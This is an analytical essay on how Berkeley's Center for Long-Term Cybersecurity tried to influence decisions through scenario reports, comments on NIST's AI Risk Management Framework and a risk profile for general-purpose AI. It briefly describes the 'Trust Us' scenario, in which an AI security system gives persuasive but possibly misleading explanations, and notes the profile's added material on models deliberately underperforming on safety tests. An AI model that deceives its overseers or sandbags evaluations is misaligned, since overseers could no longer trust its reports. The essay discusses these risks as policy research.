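# From future scenarios to AI standards: the theory of change of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

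## The founding idea and the scenario reports, 2014 to 2023

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its researchers try to anticipate the security problems digital technology will cause some years ahead, and to share their thinking with people in government and industry early enough to be useful. The center was established in November 2014 with a grant from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private philanthropy in California, and opened in the university's School of Information early in 2015. It began with scenarios, stories about how the digital world might look in a few years. Since 2018 it has also run the AI Security Initiative, a program that writes guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence.

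In its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* (2023), the center says part of its mission is to "help decision-makers act with foresight". That phrase rests on a theory of change, an account of how an organization's work is supposed to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. Roughly, researchers first describe a problem that does not exist yet or that few people have noticed. Then someone with authority over a budget, a product or a rule takes the description seriously and does something now that would otherwise have happened later or never. As a result, the harm is smaller. A university can take only the first of these steps by itself.

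Some of the people with that authority work at standards bodies, which publish agreed technical or management practices. The main international ones are ISO and IEC, which issue many standards jointly. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, plays much the same role by publishing voluntary frameworks.

### The Hewlett grant

In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation gave $45 million, split equally between Berkeley, MIT and Stanford. It argued in its announcement that government and industry were working separately, and mostly on the immediate need to stop hackers and thieves. It wanted a new academic field of cyber policy that would look further ahead. The foundation's president, Larry Kramer, said that "choices we are making today" about the internet would have long-term consequences, and that people should make them with some sense of what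 was coming.

Of the three universities, MIT would look for ways to measure security, to give policymakers numbers and models to work with. Stanford would study trustworthiness and the governance of networks. Berkeley would assess the range of paths that "cybersecurity" itself might take. Steven Weber, the professor who led the grant request and became the center's faculty director, said the goal was "to map out what the cyber security problem itself will come to mean", as Schaffhauser reported in *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (2014). Research that could make a difference to that future problem would follow.

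The center was founded on a bet that the meaning of "cybersecurity" would change. In 2014, a security officer protected networks, devices and files. If sensors became able to detect people's moods, that officer might also have to protect records of employees' moods, and nobody had done the research needed to protect them.

### How a scenario is supposed to reach a decision

Weber had been arguing for scenarios long before the center existed. In "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" (2000), Weber and three other scholars of international relations, Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, urged their field to supplement its search for general laws with concrete scenarios. The same four returned to the argument in *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (2007), writing that five decades of well-funded theory-building had produced very little that was both useful and reliable.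 The generalizations that held up were close to trivial, such as that neighboring states fight more wars than distant ones and that weak states seldom attack strong ones. Such laws barely help a minister predict what will happen in a particular country.

Scenario planning is one answer. It means writing several different plausible futures, none offered as a prediction, to test decisions made today. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell pioneered it in corporate planning during the oil shocks of the 1970s. The center took it over for *Cybersecurity Futures 2020* (2016), its first scenario report, and thought this might be one of the first attempts to use the method in a university to shape a research agenda. Across that report and the later rounds, the procedure has four steps:

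1. Find the forces that matter most and are hardest to call. The center deliberately looked outside computer security, at things like health care, markets and social norms, because specialists tend to watch only their own field.
2. Combine those forces into contrasting stories. Each needs a causal logic that holds together, and the authors exaggerate the most important elements so that the differences show.
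3. Put the stories in front of people from government, business and universities, and record how they react.
4. Ask what those people would need to understand or do differently if such a world arrived, and which of those things they could start on now.

The last step connects the story to the present. In the 2020 report, the section on each future's "way forward" listed the work that researchers in that future would wish they had been doing in 2016. For the world of mood-reading sensors, the list included modeling the components of emotion in sensor data and working out what "secure" would mean for such data.

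### Cybersecurity Futures 2020

The first round started in May 2015, when about 40 executives, academics and officials met in Marin County, north of San Francisco, according to Government Technology's *Cybersecurity Will Soon Just Be Security*, a 2016 article from the San Francisco Chronicle. The wider group that the center consulted produced five prototype stories. Three graduate students wrote the first drafts, and more than 100 people contributed in some way. The center published the result in spring 2016 with Hewlett's money.

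In "The New Normal", internet users assume that thieves will get their data, and they stop expecting the police to help. In "Omega", algorithms can predict, and therefore manipulate, an individual's behavior. In "Bubble 2.0", advertising-funded internet companies crash, and criminals and firms race to buy the data that the bankrupt companies leave behind. In "Intentional Internet of Things", governments lead the spread of connected devices, which brings real public benefits but also gives hackers many new openings, while "Sensorium" is about emotions.

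The center drew ten conclusions from the set. A few are hard to disagree with, such as "there is no silver bullet in cybersecurity." One of the more specific ones is that many makers of connected devices would be newcomers with little incentive to secure them, which gave governments and international organizations a chance to act. The center closed by hoping that universities, governments, firms and standards bodies would adopt the research and policy agendas that came out of the exercise, so it already saw standards bodies as an audience in 2016.

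The Christian Science Monitor's *Will emotions be hackable?* reports that Weber said at the Washington launch that the aim was to get people "to plan for the landscape". Ed Felten, then the US government's deputy chief technology officer, guessed there that people would start to think harder about the image they project to the devices around them. So a senior official at the launch was thinking along the lines the authors wanted, but the article does not cover what, if anything, he did about it afterwards.

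### Cybersecurity Futures 2025 and the "Trust Us" scenario

For the next round, the center partnered with CNA, a nonprofit research organization that works mainly for the US government, and the World Economic Forum, the Geneva body that runs the Davos meetings. HP and Qualcomm were the main sponsors. The center wrote four scenarios in 2017, and the team took them to workshops in seven cities in 2018, according to *Cybersecurity Futures 2025* (2019), CNA's press release for the report. A major aim was now to compare reactions between countries.

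Reactions differed by location. *Cybersecurity Futures 2025* (2019), a set of slides from a workshop that June, tabulates answers to the question of who would save the day if things went wrong. People in Palo Alto said it would have to be the large firms. People in Munich had no such firms and did not trust governments in this area, so they wondered about a citizens' movement. People in Singapore thought things probably wouldn't go badly wrong, but that the government would fix them if they did. Across locations, people had lost faith in international "cyber norms", and the team concluded that the gravest threat was shifting from stealing data to manipulating it.

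In one scenario, governments fail to contain quantum computing. In another, the world has too much accurate information about everybody. In a third, some countries nationalize the internet while others leave it to companies. The fourth, "Trust Us", is about AI.

The scenario starts with digital insecurity so bad that the internet economy nearly collapses. Companies respond by turning security over to SafetyNet, a network of AI systems that detects intrusions and patches vulnerabilities in real time. SafetyNet makes big institutions safe, but it does so by monitoring everything. This divides cyberspace into a monitored zone that is very secure and the old internet, which is more private and more dangerous. Most people have long since lost their privacy, and they also begin to distrust the system. The AI can explain its decisions well, but it can also predict exactly what its listeners want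 to hear, so a satisfying explanation is no longer good evidence that the decision was sound.

The presenters gave three reasons to find this credible in 2019. Machine learning might be near an inflection point, security was becoming one of its more lucrative uses, and people could need decades to settle what kind of relationship to have with AI.

To help participants decide what to do in 2019, the team gave them a grid. They placed each outcome the stories had suggested to them by how good or bad it would be for US interests and how probable it seemed. The position determined the response, which was to prevent probable bad outcomes, hedge against improbable bad ones, try to maximize probable good ones, and invest smartly in improbable good ones. One of the most common answers was close to "Trust Us", with advanced technologies combining until people find themselves "disempowered to decide,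 or even subservient". Whether an official should try to prevent that outcome or only hedge against it depended on how probable the official thought it was.

This makes the decision depend on a participant's own guess at a probability. In 2016 the center had told readers that it was "not particularly useful" to debate which scenario was more likely. The grid reintroduces likelihood, though for single outcomes rather than whole scenarios. I think this shows a limit of the method more than a contradiction, because nobody can divide a budget between five futures without some view of how likely each one is.

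The slides also make more specific suggestions under the heading of data integrity, though these are not presented as consequences of "Trust Us" alone. The US government could set standards for datasets, including the formats in which holders of federal research grants submit data. There might also be room for a new field of quality assurance for machine learning, "like a set of certifications for AI systems as a whole". Such certification is directly relevant to the SafetyNet problem because it would give people evidence beyond what the system reports about itself.

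### Cybersecurity Futures 2030

The center had launched its AI program by the time the 2025 report appeared, and it kept writing scenarios. In August 2020 it issued a set on security after the pandemic. Lynch recommended the set as thought-provoking and not too technical in *Scenarios for the Post-Pandemic Future of Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley CLCT* (2020). The third big round followed in 2023, again with CNA and the World Economic Forum, and with gifts from Fortinet, Meta, Okta and the energy company Repsol.

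The center wrote four scenarios between January and April, this time built around trade-offs decision-makers would face between goals they all wanted. From May to September the partners ran workshops in Dubai, Washington, Kigali, New Delhi and Singapore, and one online for Europe. The findings came out in December as the World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2030* (2023). The main finding was that participants everywhere feared technology and crime were moving faster than anyone's ability to tell which products and information to trust. The authors expected security work to shift from keeping data secret to showing where data came from and that it is genuine. Participants also asked for trusted standards in cybersecurity and AI security, with more urgency and agreement than on most subjects.

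They mentioned AI about ten times as often as any other emerging technology. The authors did not make too much of this, because ChatGPT was a few months old and people interpret stories about the future through whatever is on their minds at the time. The authors also acknowledged that one workshop in New Delhi cannot represent India. The center had moved into AI standards about five years earlier, so the demand for them cannot explain that move.

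The advice at the end is broad. A table pairs aims with actions, and for limiting transnational cybercrime it recommends that governments find ways to prevent mass unemployment from automation. That may be right, but a ministry could agree with it without changing anything it does. The authors seem to have recognized this, since they promised a next phase of work with decision-makers on priorities. Lynch, then the director of the Coalition for Networked Information, called the report "very valuable longer-term thinking" and expected it to help organizations with their strategic planning.

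### Judging the scenarios

From the start, the center proposed judging a set of scenarios by whether it helps people gain insight into futures in which cybersecurity means something different. It rejected counting how many came true, because scenarios are not predictions. But insight is too weak a test, because someone can gain it at a workshop and still sign the same contracts as before.

Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, offered a better test when he told the San Francisco Chronicle that trying to anticipate is worth a lot even when the guesses are wrong, "because it gives you the ability to react quickly". One could check this by comparing organizations that sent people to the workshops with similar ones that did not, to see which reacted faster when something went wrong. Weaker but still useful evidence would be a dated decision at a named organization, with somebody involved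 saying the scenarios were a reason for it.

Weber and Nick Merrill, another Berkeley researcher, reviewed the scenarios in *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (Merrill and Weber, 2025). They credit the scenarios with correctly anticipating that AI and quantum computing would advance in jumps and that governments would come to treat chips and AI as national assets. They think the scenarios underestimated how far governments and companies would merge their capabilities and how much damage synthetic media would do. They concede that the scenarios missed the movement of talent between companies, attacks through suppliers, and ransomware, which locks a victim's data until someone pays. Ransomware, which they call an "ironic and unacceptable miss", grew through a new business model in which criminals rent their tools to other criminals, but the scenario team had been looking at technologies.

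It is an unusually honest piece of self-criticism, but it mostly measures accuracy, which the center had rejected as a measure in 2016, and it names no organization that made a different decision because of the scenarios. For example, Merrill and Weber note that NIST brought forward its timetable for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. They take this as a sign that the field moved faster than forecasters expected, but they do not claim that anyone at NIST acted because of a scenario.

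Accuracy still matters somewhat, because scenarios can only prepare people for the kinds of trouble they include. A hospital director who had worked through all four stories in 2019 would have had no practice in handling the attack most likely to close the hospital.

Outside evaluations do not settle whether the scenarios changed any decisions. In 2016, Hewlett hired the consultants Camber Collective to review its cyber grants at the halfway point. Their evaluation, which the Hewlett Foundation (2018) published, praised a $380,000 grant to Harvard, which had produced an influential report called "Don't Panic", as inexpensive and quick to produce results. It found the results of the three $15 million grants "less clear", partly because such large grants needed more time. The final review was Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). Its main finding, according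 to the Hewlett Foundation's summary, is that the foundation helped to build a more robust cyber field, but that could have happened even if no scenario changed a decision.

The center itself is the decision-maker most likely to have changed course because of the scenarios. The stated purpose of the first round was to shape research. In January 2016, when drafts of the scenarios were already circulating, the center gave out about $900,000 for research projects, including one on sensors that read the body. The scenarios "Omega" and "Trust Us" both made powerful algorithms central to security before the center set up a program on AI. In its 2023 annual report, the center says it had been anticipating tools like ChatGPT for years. This is all consistent with the scenarios having shaped the center's agenda, though the center does not trace the AI program to any particular scenario.

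The two lines of work have run side by side since then. The center's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists the scenarios under "A Focus on the Future" and the AI program under "Helping Leaders Act on Foresight". The following year's report keeps that division. It lists workshops, a publication and a presentation at Davos as achievements of the scenario work, while for the AI program it lists companies and government agencies that, by the center's account, had used the program's guidance.

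## The AI Security Initiative and its turn to standards, 2018 to early 2023

In its report for 2023, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity says the AI Security Initiative launched "five years ago", which means 2018, or early 2019 counting from the report's publication. Jessica Newman, a researcher who compares countries' AI policies, became the Initiative's director. The Initiative started with a broad scope. *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*, an entry in Digital Watch's online guide to technology policy, lists automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and new forms of warfare among the dangers the Initiative studied.

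For about its first two years, the Initiative mostly surveyed what governments and companies were doing about AI. In 2021, its researchers began drafting text for other organizations' rules.

### Surveys and case studies

The first major publication, "Toward AI Security", came out in February 2019. It compared the AI policies of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the United Arab Emirates, India, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It also drew on data from a larger group of 27 countries with AI plans. Only half of the strategies discussed making AI systems robust against cyberattacks, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, and only two mentioned online disinformation and manipulation. China and the United States shared many stated priorities, including reliable systems and the ethical use of AI in the military.

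A list of gaps like this is useful to an official who is already writing a national strategy and wants to know what other countries have left out. The recommendations were uneven. One was to hold the technology industry accountable, but it left the official to work out how. A more practical one was for governments to write safety and robustness into their purchasing rules and grant conditions, which they can do without a new law because they already buy AI systems and pay for AI research. MeriTalk noted that this was similar in direction to an executive order on AI that President Trump had issued the same week, though the timing rules out the report as a cause of the order.

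The report also argued that countries should coordinate soon, because "lock-in" would make coordination harder the longer they waited. Once companies have built products in a certain way and agencies have written rules around them, changing course is expensive. The scenarios had given decision-makers a reason to think about distant problems, and lock-in added a reason to act on them immediately, even if the worst harms were years off.

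Newman used the argument again in 2020, in three case studies of organizations trying to put AI ethics principles into practice. By then companies and governments had published about 85 sets of principles, with broad agreement on things like privacy, fairness and human control. According to VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*, Newman thought the debate had focused too much on what was needed and too little on how to do it. The research included interviews with people at each organization, such as Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz.

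The Microsoft case was about AETHER, an internal AI ethics committee with seven working groups. Employees could raise concerns with it, and its reports went to senior management. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, writes that people doubted the committee's influence after Microsoft won a $10 billion contract for the US Defense Department's cloud computing in 2019. AETHER never published an objection, though it apparently raised a policy concern at an executives' retreat that year. In Wright's view, the committee's real effect was still unknown.

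The second case was OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, so that people could study possible misuse before the full release. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. The staged release also delayed benefits and made independent evaluation harder. The third case was the set of AI principles that 42 countries signed in May 2019 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The G20 then endorsed identical principles. Each signatory still had to decide what the principles required at home.

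In all three cases, somebody had agreed to a principle and then had to invent the procedure for applying it. An engineer told to make a system "accountable" still doesn't know what to do. Somebody has to write guidance that translates the principle into specific steps, and in 2021 the US government started looking for help writing it.

### The NIST framework

Congress directed NIST to produce a framework for managing AI risks in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. NIST intended it to be voluntary and to suit organizations of any size, in any sector, for any use of AI.

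The framework sorts the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and who is responsible for what. "Map" means establishing what a system is for and what could go wrong. "Measure" means assessing those risks, and "Manage" means prioritizing and addressing them. NIST wants organizations to repeat this work throughout a system's life, with governance as part of the other three functions. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each function. NIST says organizations may borrow "as many – or as few" of these as they like.

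NIST asked for public comments at each stage of drafting. A group of UC Berkeley researchers responded to the first request for information in September 2021, the concept paper in January 2022, the initial draft that April, and then the second draft. Commenting is the usual way to influence a document like this, but an agency with few staff and many comments can agree with a suggestion and still have nobody to write the pages needed to implement it.

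*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) was an attempt to get around that problem. Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, all at Berkeley, wrote the paper and revised it in February 2023, after NIST had released version 1.0 of its framework. They assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write detailed guidance on risks with very high or catastrophic consequences for society, so they drafted text that it could adopt.

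This assumption is sensible, but it covers only one reason an agency might leave something out. NIST depends on companies choosing to use its frameworks, and in 2022 many people in industry thought talk of AI catastrophes was far-fetched. Ready-made text would help a lot if NIST was short of staff, but much less if it was worried about losing its audience. The guidance could still be used if NIST left it out, because it was also written for organizations using the framework and for other standards bodies, which did not need NIST's permission to adopt it.

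### From voluntary guidance to binding rules

Why put so much effort into a document that nobody has to obey? Barrett and colleagues were counting on soft law, meaning norms and guidance without legal force, to affect what happens under hard law, meaning binding legislation and regulation. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A respected body publishes voluntary guidance on managing a risk.
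2. Some developers follow it, and it starts to look like normal good practice.
3. After an accident, a court has to decide whether the developer took due care, meaning the care one could reasonably expect of it. The guidance is evidence of what that care would have been. Insurers can use it in the same way before an accident, when they decide whom to cover and at what price.
4. Legislators or regulators who later want binding rules find tested text already in existence, and make parts of it compulsory.

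The third step matters most because it gives a company a financial reason to follow guidance that no law imposes. If a hospital sues the maker of an AI system that failed, the hospital's lawyer can point to the published guidance and ask why the company didn't follow it. Without that guidance, the two sides' experts would argue about what a careful company would have done.

The same page can also help the defendant if its guidance is loose, because a company can follow it with little effort and then present this as proof of care. The Playbook's "as many – or as few" wording makes that easier, because it is hard to say what would count as failing to follow optional guidance. So the chain depends on guidance specific enough for a court or an insurer to tell whether a company followed it, which is a large part of why the authors cared about detail.

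The other weakness is delay. Step four may come years after step one, or never, and companies in a hurry can build many systems in the meantime. No lawsuit can repair the kind of harm the authors feared most. For catastrophic risks, the chain therefore has to work beforehand, through fear of liability, and a small firm with little money to lose may not be very afraid.

### Ready now, or for the roadmap

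Barrett and colleagues separated ideas that were ready to go into version 1.0 or be used alongside it from those that belonged on a roadmap for later versions or separate publications. The two most relevant criteria for the first group were that an auditor should be able to check whether an organization had followed the guidance, and that the guidance should stay usable for about ten years.

Four kinds of guidance passed:

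- identifying unintended uses and misuses of a system;
- including the factors that could lead to catastrophe in risk and impact assessments;
- identifying and reducing harms to human rights;
- reporting information about a system's risks.

The main item on the roadmap was a profile, a document adapting the framework to one kind of technology, for general-purpose AI.

Under the first item, developers would list misuse cases early in development. For example, a team planning a language model that answers customers' e-mails for banks would have to write down what else somebody could do with it. Somebody could use it to send thousands of people convincing messages that seem to come from their bank, or get the model to reveal another customer's details.

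Next, the team has to decide how bad each of these would be. For this, Barrett and colleagues adapted a scale from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing risks to information systems. The original has five levels, from very low (negligible effects) to very high (several severe or catastrophic effects on an organization or even the whole country). One leaked account would rate near the bottom. Simultaneous break-ins at every bank using the model would rate much higher, although the same flaw might cause both.

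Doing this before training gives the company more options. It can leave out certain data, plan limits on who gets access, or decide to build something narrower, whereas afterwards it may only be able to add filters.

The exercise does well on both criteria, up to a point. An auditor can check that the list exists, that it predates the decision to train the model, and that the company acted on each serious entry. But an auditor cannot easily check that the list is complete, and a misuse left off it may be the most important one. The instruction is durable because it does not depend on how a particular model works. It would have made sense for a spam filter in 2012, as it does for an AI agent now.

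The ten-year test favored general text, which lasts longer but is less help to an engineer with a specific model. A recommended score on a named benchmark might be very useful for a year and useless after that. The test therefore excluded some of the advice that would have been most precise when the framework came out. One purpose of the roadmap was to compensate for this, because separate documents can go into detail and are easier to replace.

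Even the general layer has begun to change in less than ten years. By August 2026, NIST had posted a notice that it was updating AI RMF 1.0, about three and a half years after releasing it. The 2022 guidance is still usable, since listing misuse cases would fit almost any successor, but anyone who tied a procedure to the numbered parts of version 1.0 will probably have to redo some of the work.

### The grants

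Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker concerned with advanced AI, paid for some of this work. In July 2021 it recommended giving the center $25,000 for the Initiative's work on developing AI standards and putting them into practice. It recommended giving another $300,000 for related work to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit that supports university researchers.

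In April 2022 Open Philanthropy again funded both the center, with a $20,000 gift, and the nonprofit, with a $210,000 grant. In 2024 the amounts rose to $200,000 for the center and $713,000 for the nonprofit, according to Open Philanthropy. By then the stated purpose was to develop risk management frameworks and analyze AI standards.

These six grants total $1,468,000, more than four fifths of which went to the nonprofit. The total is about a tenth of the $15 million Hewlett gave to found the center. Drafting standards costs less than most things a funder could do about AI, so even a modest chance of changing what large developers do might justify the money.

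All six grants fell under Open Philanthropy's work on potential risks from advanced AI, which fits the 2022 paper's focus on catastrophe. But in its report for 2022, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity told supporters that its researchers' input had strengthened the AI RMF "to support human rights, eliminate bias, and reduce inequality", without mentioning catastrophic risk. Both descriptions can be true, since the paper also has guidance on human rights, but they would need different evidence. A stronger passage on bias would not show whether NIST had accepted the argument about catastrophe.

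### Tests and audits instead of more text

Some specialists thought governments were already putting too much of their effort into writing standards. In July 2022, two policy centers at Georgetown and Stanford brought together security experts from industry, universities and government. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) set out the recommendations most of them supported, including that policymakers "move beyond standards-writing" and provide test beds, or make audits possible, to assess the security of AI models.

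Their reason was that machine learning is too broad for a general standard to answer the questions developers have. A developer wants to know how to verify that a particular model is secure, or which technique will stop an attacker from finding out whose records were in the training data. High-level guidance encourages the developer to think about these questions but doesn't answer them. They pointed to the Face Recognition Vendor Test as a better approach. Developers can use this voluntary NIST program to look for biases in their systems. Governments could pick a few high-risk situations and build similar tools for finding security weaknesses, and would also learn how vulnerable existing products were and whether this was improving.

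This is a serious objection to the Initiative's approach. A company can have excellent documentation and still have a model that any competent attacker could compromise, and only testing the model would reveal that weakness.

The best reply is that an audit needs criteria, so someone has to decide beforehand which dangers matter and what counts as dealing with them. Barrett and colleagues were trying to write those criteria down when they asked for guidance an auditor could check. Testing also tends to come late, because it requires a model to test. Musser and colleagues themselves explain that fixing a weakness in a trained model may mean retraining it at great expense, and that sometimes no fix is possible. A list of misuses drawn up at the design stage is available while the design is still easy to change.

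The workshop did not oppose government guidance either. Its first recommendation was that organizations use a risk management framework throughout a system's life. So the two camps agree on more than the phrase "move beyond" suggests, and NIST's face recognition program shows that one agency can do both jobs.

Still, the reply answers only part of the objection. An auditor working from the 2022 guidance would mostly check what a company did, such as whether it made a list and acted on it. Musser and colleagues wanted to know whether the model itself would hold up. Good procedures make that more likely, but only tests could show how much more likely.

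### What NIST took up

The finished AI RMF addresses catastrophic risk in one sentence, which says that where such risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage them sufficiently. This is striking for a voluntary government framework in January 2023, and it is in the spirit of what the Berkeley group had asked for, but it lacks the detailed procedures the group had drafted.

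Others were asking NIST for similar things. Chaudhari, in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, urged it to take unlikely disasters seriously, for instance a race between the United States and China to deploy AI weapons without proper precautions. Since several groups wanted similar changes, NIST might have written the same sentence without the Berkeley comments. Better evidence of Berkeley's influence would be a passage that was missing from one draft, proposed in recognizable words in the Berkeley comments, and included in the next draft. The center's annual reports identify no such passage. In the report for 2023, its directors write that the Initiative's research "has informed regulation like the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", which also overstates the framework's status, since it is voluntary.

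The center published Newman's *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence* in early 2023 as a complement to the AI RMF. Newman spent about a year on it, drawing on interviews, policy documents and an expert workshop in July 2022, according to Knowledgespeak's article of the same name. The taxonomy breaks the qualities that NIST associates with trustworthy AI into 150 more specific properties, arranged by the seven stages of a system's life at which a team should consider them. Jacob Jimenez, who made a visual guide to the taxonomy, counts 61 properties in the first stage, planning and design. Like the 2022 paper, the taxonomy favors early action, but in a form that a product team can work through.

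NIST lists the taxonomy in its online resource center for AI, with the date December 7, 2023. The Berkeley center's annual report presents this as an honor, calling the taxonomy "one of a small number of external resources selected for inclusion". The number was small, but according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, where the listing appears, users of the framework submit the entries, and inclusion does not imply endorsement. Staff check that an entry accurately maps parts of the AI RMF to something freely available and that it is not an advertisement. Microsoft and a software industry association also have documents on the page. The listing is therefore good evidence that NIST staff found that the taxonomy represented their framework correctly. It also put Newman's work where people using the AI RMF might find it.

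The center reports that several companies and government agencies have incorporated the taxonomy into how they govern AI, which would be the kind of changed decision its theory of change requires. This is hard to confirm because the annual report does not name the organizations, so outsiders cannot ask them what they did differently.

Version 1.0 of the framework did not include the profile for general-purpose AI, the largest item on the 2022 roadmap. The Berkeley researchers had begun writing their own profile before the framework came out.

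## Guidance for general-purpose models and risk limits, 2023 to early 2025

The Berkeley researchers' 2023 profile covers general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The same model can run a chatbot, a coding assistant and a hospital's records system, so one flaw can turn up in all of them. The companies that build those products often can't find or fix the flaw themselves.

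In January 2025, Barrett, Newman and colleagues issued version 1.1 under the title *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They shifted the focus from finished products to the underlying models and added material on newer concerns, such as models that deliberately do badly on safety tests.

### The four functions and nine steps

NIST divides each of the AI RMF's four functions into numbered parts. Map 1.5, for example, covers how much risk an organization will tolerate. Barrett and colleagues follow this order, adding advice for general-purpose models and the passages from NIST's Playbook that they think matter most. Where NIST's general advice is enough, they add nothing. A company that already uses the AI RMF can keep its procedures and look up the extra advice under the same numbers.

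There are dozens of entries, so the team picked out nine steps as the minimum it expects of any user.

| Function | High-priority steps |
|---|---|
| Govern | Take on the risk work your organization is best placed to do; report risks to regulators, customers and others affected |
| Map | Set limits on unacceptable risk; identify foreseeable uses and misuses; work out whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe |
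| Measure | Have testers attack the model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses; keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet |
| Manage | Go back over all of these steps before each major decision to proceed; put controls in place, such as outside audits and staged release |

Under Map, a company planning a model that will be very good at chemistry would list poison-making as a foreseeable misuse and decide beforehand how much help would be too much. Under Measure, it would hire chemists to try to get that help out of the model. If they got more than the limit allows, then under Manage the company would hold the model back until it had fixed the problem. Under Govern, the developer is responsible for all this, because a school that buys a chemistry tutoring app has no way to test the model before release.

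For the step on risk limits, Barrett and colleagues rely on the one sentence about catastrophic risk in NIST's framework. They quote it under Map 1.5 and advise developers to write policies that implement it. This gave them an official basis for procedures that NIST had not written.

The team revised its drafts through online workshops and interviews, and posted them for public comment. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and civil society gave feedback. That many readers will catch a lot of mistakes, but some worked for companies that would have to follow the guidance and so have a reason to want it lenient.

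The team also tested version 1.0 on four models that had already been released: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. It rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear where it found too little information. The team acknowledged that it had only public information and was working after the models' release. The trial therefore shows that outsiders can use the nine steps to grade a developer, but not that following the steps would have led to a safer model.

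### Raising compute in steps

Developers often can't predict what a larger model will be able to do. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that they increase training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, by no more than threefold at a time and run tests after each increase. A dangerous ability may appear in partial form in a smaller model, when it is easier to address.

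Suppose a company has trained a model with 10^25 operations and wants to reach 10^26. The first figure is the one the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", and the second comes from a 2023 US executive order. Two threefold steps multiply compute by nine, which is not quite enough, so the company needs at least three:

10^25 → 3 × 10^25 → 9 × 10^25 → 10^26

The company could also make the three steps equal, with each multiplying compute by about 2.15. A hundredfold increase would take at least five steps, because four threefold steps multiply compute by only 81.

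If the company trains a new model from scratch at each step, the three runs above use 22 × 10^25 operations in total, more than twice as many as going straight to 10^26. Equal steps reduce the total to about 1.7 times as many. If the company can instead pause one long run to test the model along the way, it mostly loses time.

Barrett and colleagues call for these tests when a developer increases compute, data or model size, but a better training method could make a model much more capable without increasing any of them. The developer would still have to test the model before releasing it, but somebody could steal it or misuse it inside the company before then.

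### Standards bodies or labs?

The format of the Initiative's profile reflects work with standards bodies rather than with AI labs. The profile fits the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk, and a companion document matches the profile's advice to the EU's AI Act. Two philanthropic sources, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, provided the funding.

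The guidance is mainly intended for developers of the largest and most advanced models. Barrett and colleagues expect those developers to bear most of the costs, while companies that build products on the models would have little extra to do. The Berkeley team also used examples from AI labs. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it listed ways people might misuse the model. DeepMind discussed misuse and safety when it announced its models Gopher and Gato. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, helped release the language model BLOOM under a license that bans certain uses.

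NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024. The Berkeley researchers had hoped their separate profile would inform NIST's work, but the most visible borrowing went the other way, since version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile includes excerpts from NIST's.

A document that describes what labs already do is useful partly because no lab did all of it, and a lab can stop doing any of it. Barrett and colleagues cited the 2023 leadership crisis at OpenAI as a sign of how fragile voluntary commitments are when they depend on executives' support. Once a practice is part of a published minimum, a company that drops it has to explain why, perhaps to a court if the soft-law argument of 2022 is right.

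Barrett and colleagues also ask for more than common practice in several places. They apply the guidance to models that a company keeps for its own staff, and to research models, which the EU's AI Act leaves out. They want developers to arrange a direct line to their data center operators, so that someone can physically shut down the hardware in an emergency. They also want developers who plan to make a powerful model downloadable to first offer it in a form they can withdraw, and wait to see whether serious problems appear. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-1 in stages, but Barrett and colleagues did not know what safety tests it had run between stages.

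But some of the more demanding advice is only a suggestion. Developers "should" release downloadable models in stages, but they need only "consider" preparing an emergency shutdown or leaving a margin of safety below their risk limits. A company could consider both measures, decide against them, and still claim to have followed the profile.

In 2023 the team called for laws that would make such standards compulsory, while several EU countries were trying to weaken the AI Act's rules on these models. A companion policy brief asked American and European policymakers to require companies to follow risk standards and test adequately before release, with penalties for those that failed to comply, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*. CITRIS is a University of California research institute where Nonnecke directs the Policy Lab.

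### Evidence of uptake

The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity says in its annual report for 2023 that an academic AI symposium accepted the profile and that "numerous key stakeholders" endorsed it, without naming them. It also says the work was "selected for inclusion" in an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

Inclusion in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is not an endorsement, as with NIST's listing of the taxonomy. Anyone can submit a tool, including its makers, and OECD staff check submissions for accuracy and objectivity, according to the catalogue. Users can add accounts of how they applied a tool, but the OECD's entry for version 1.0, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*, has none.

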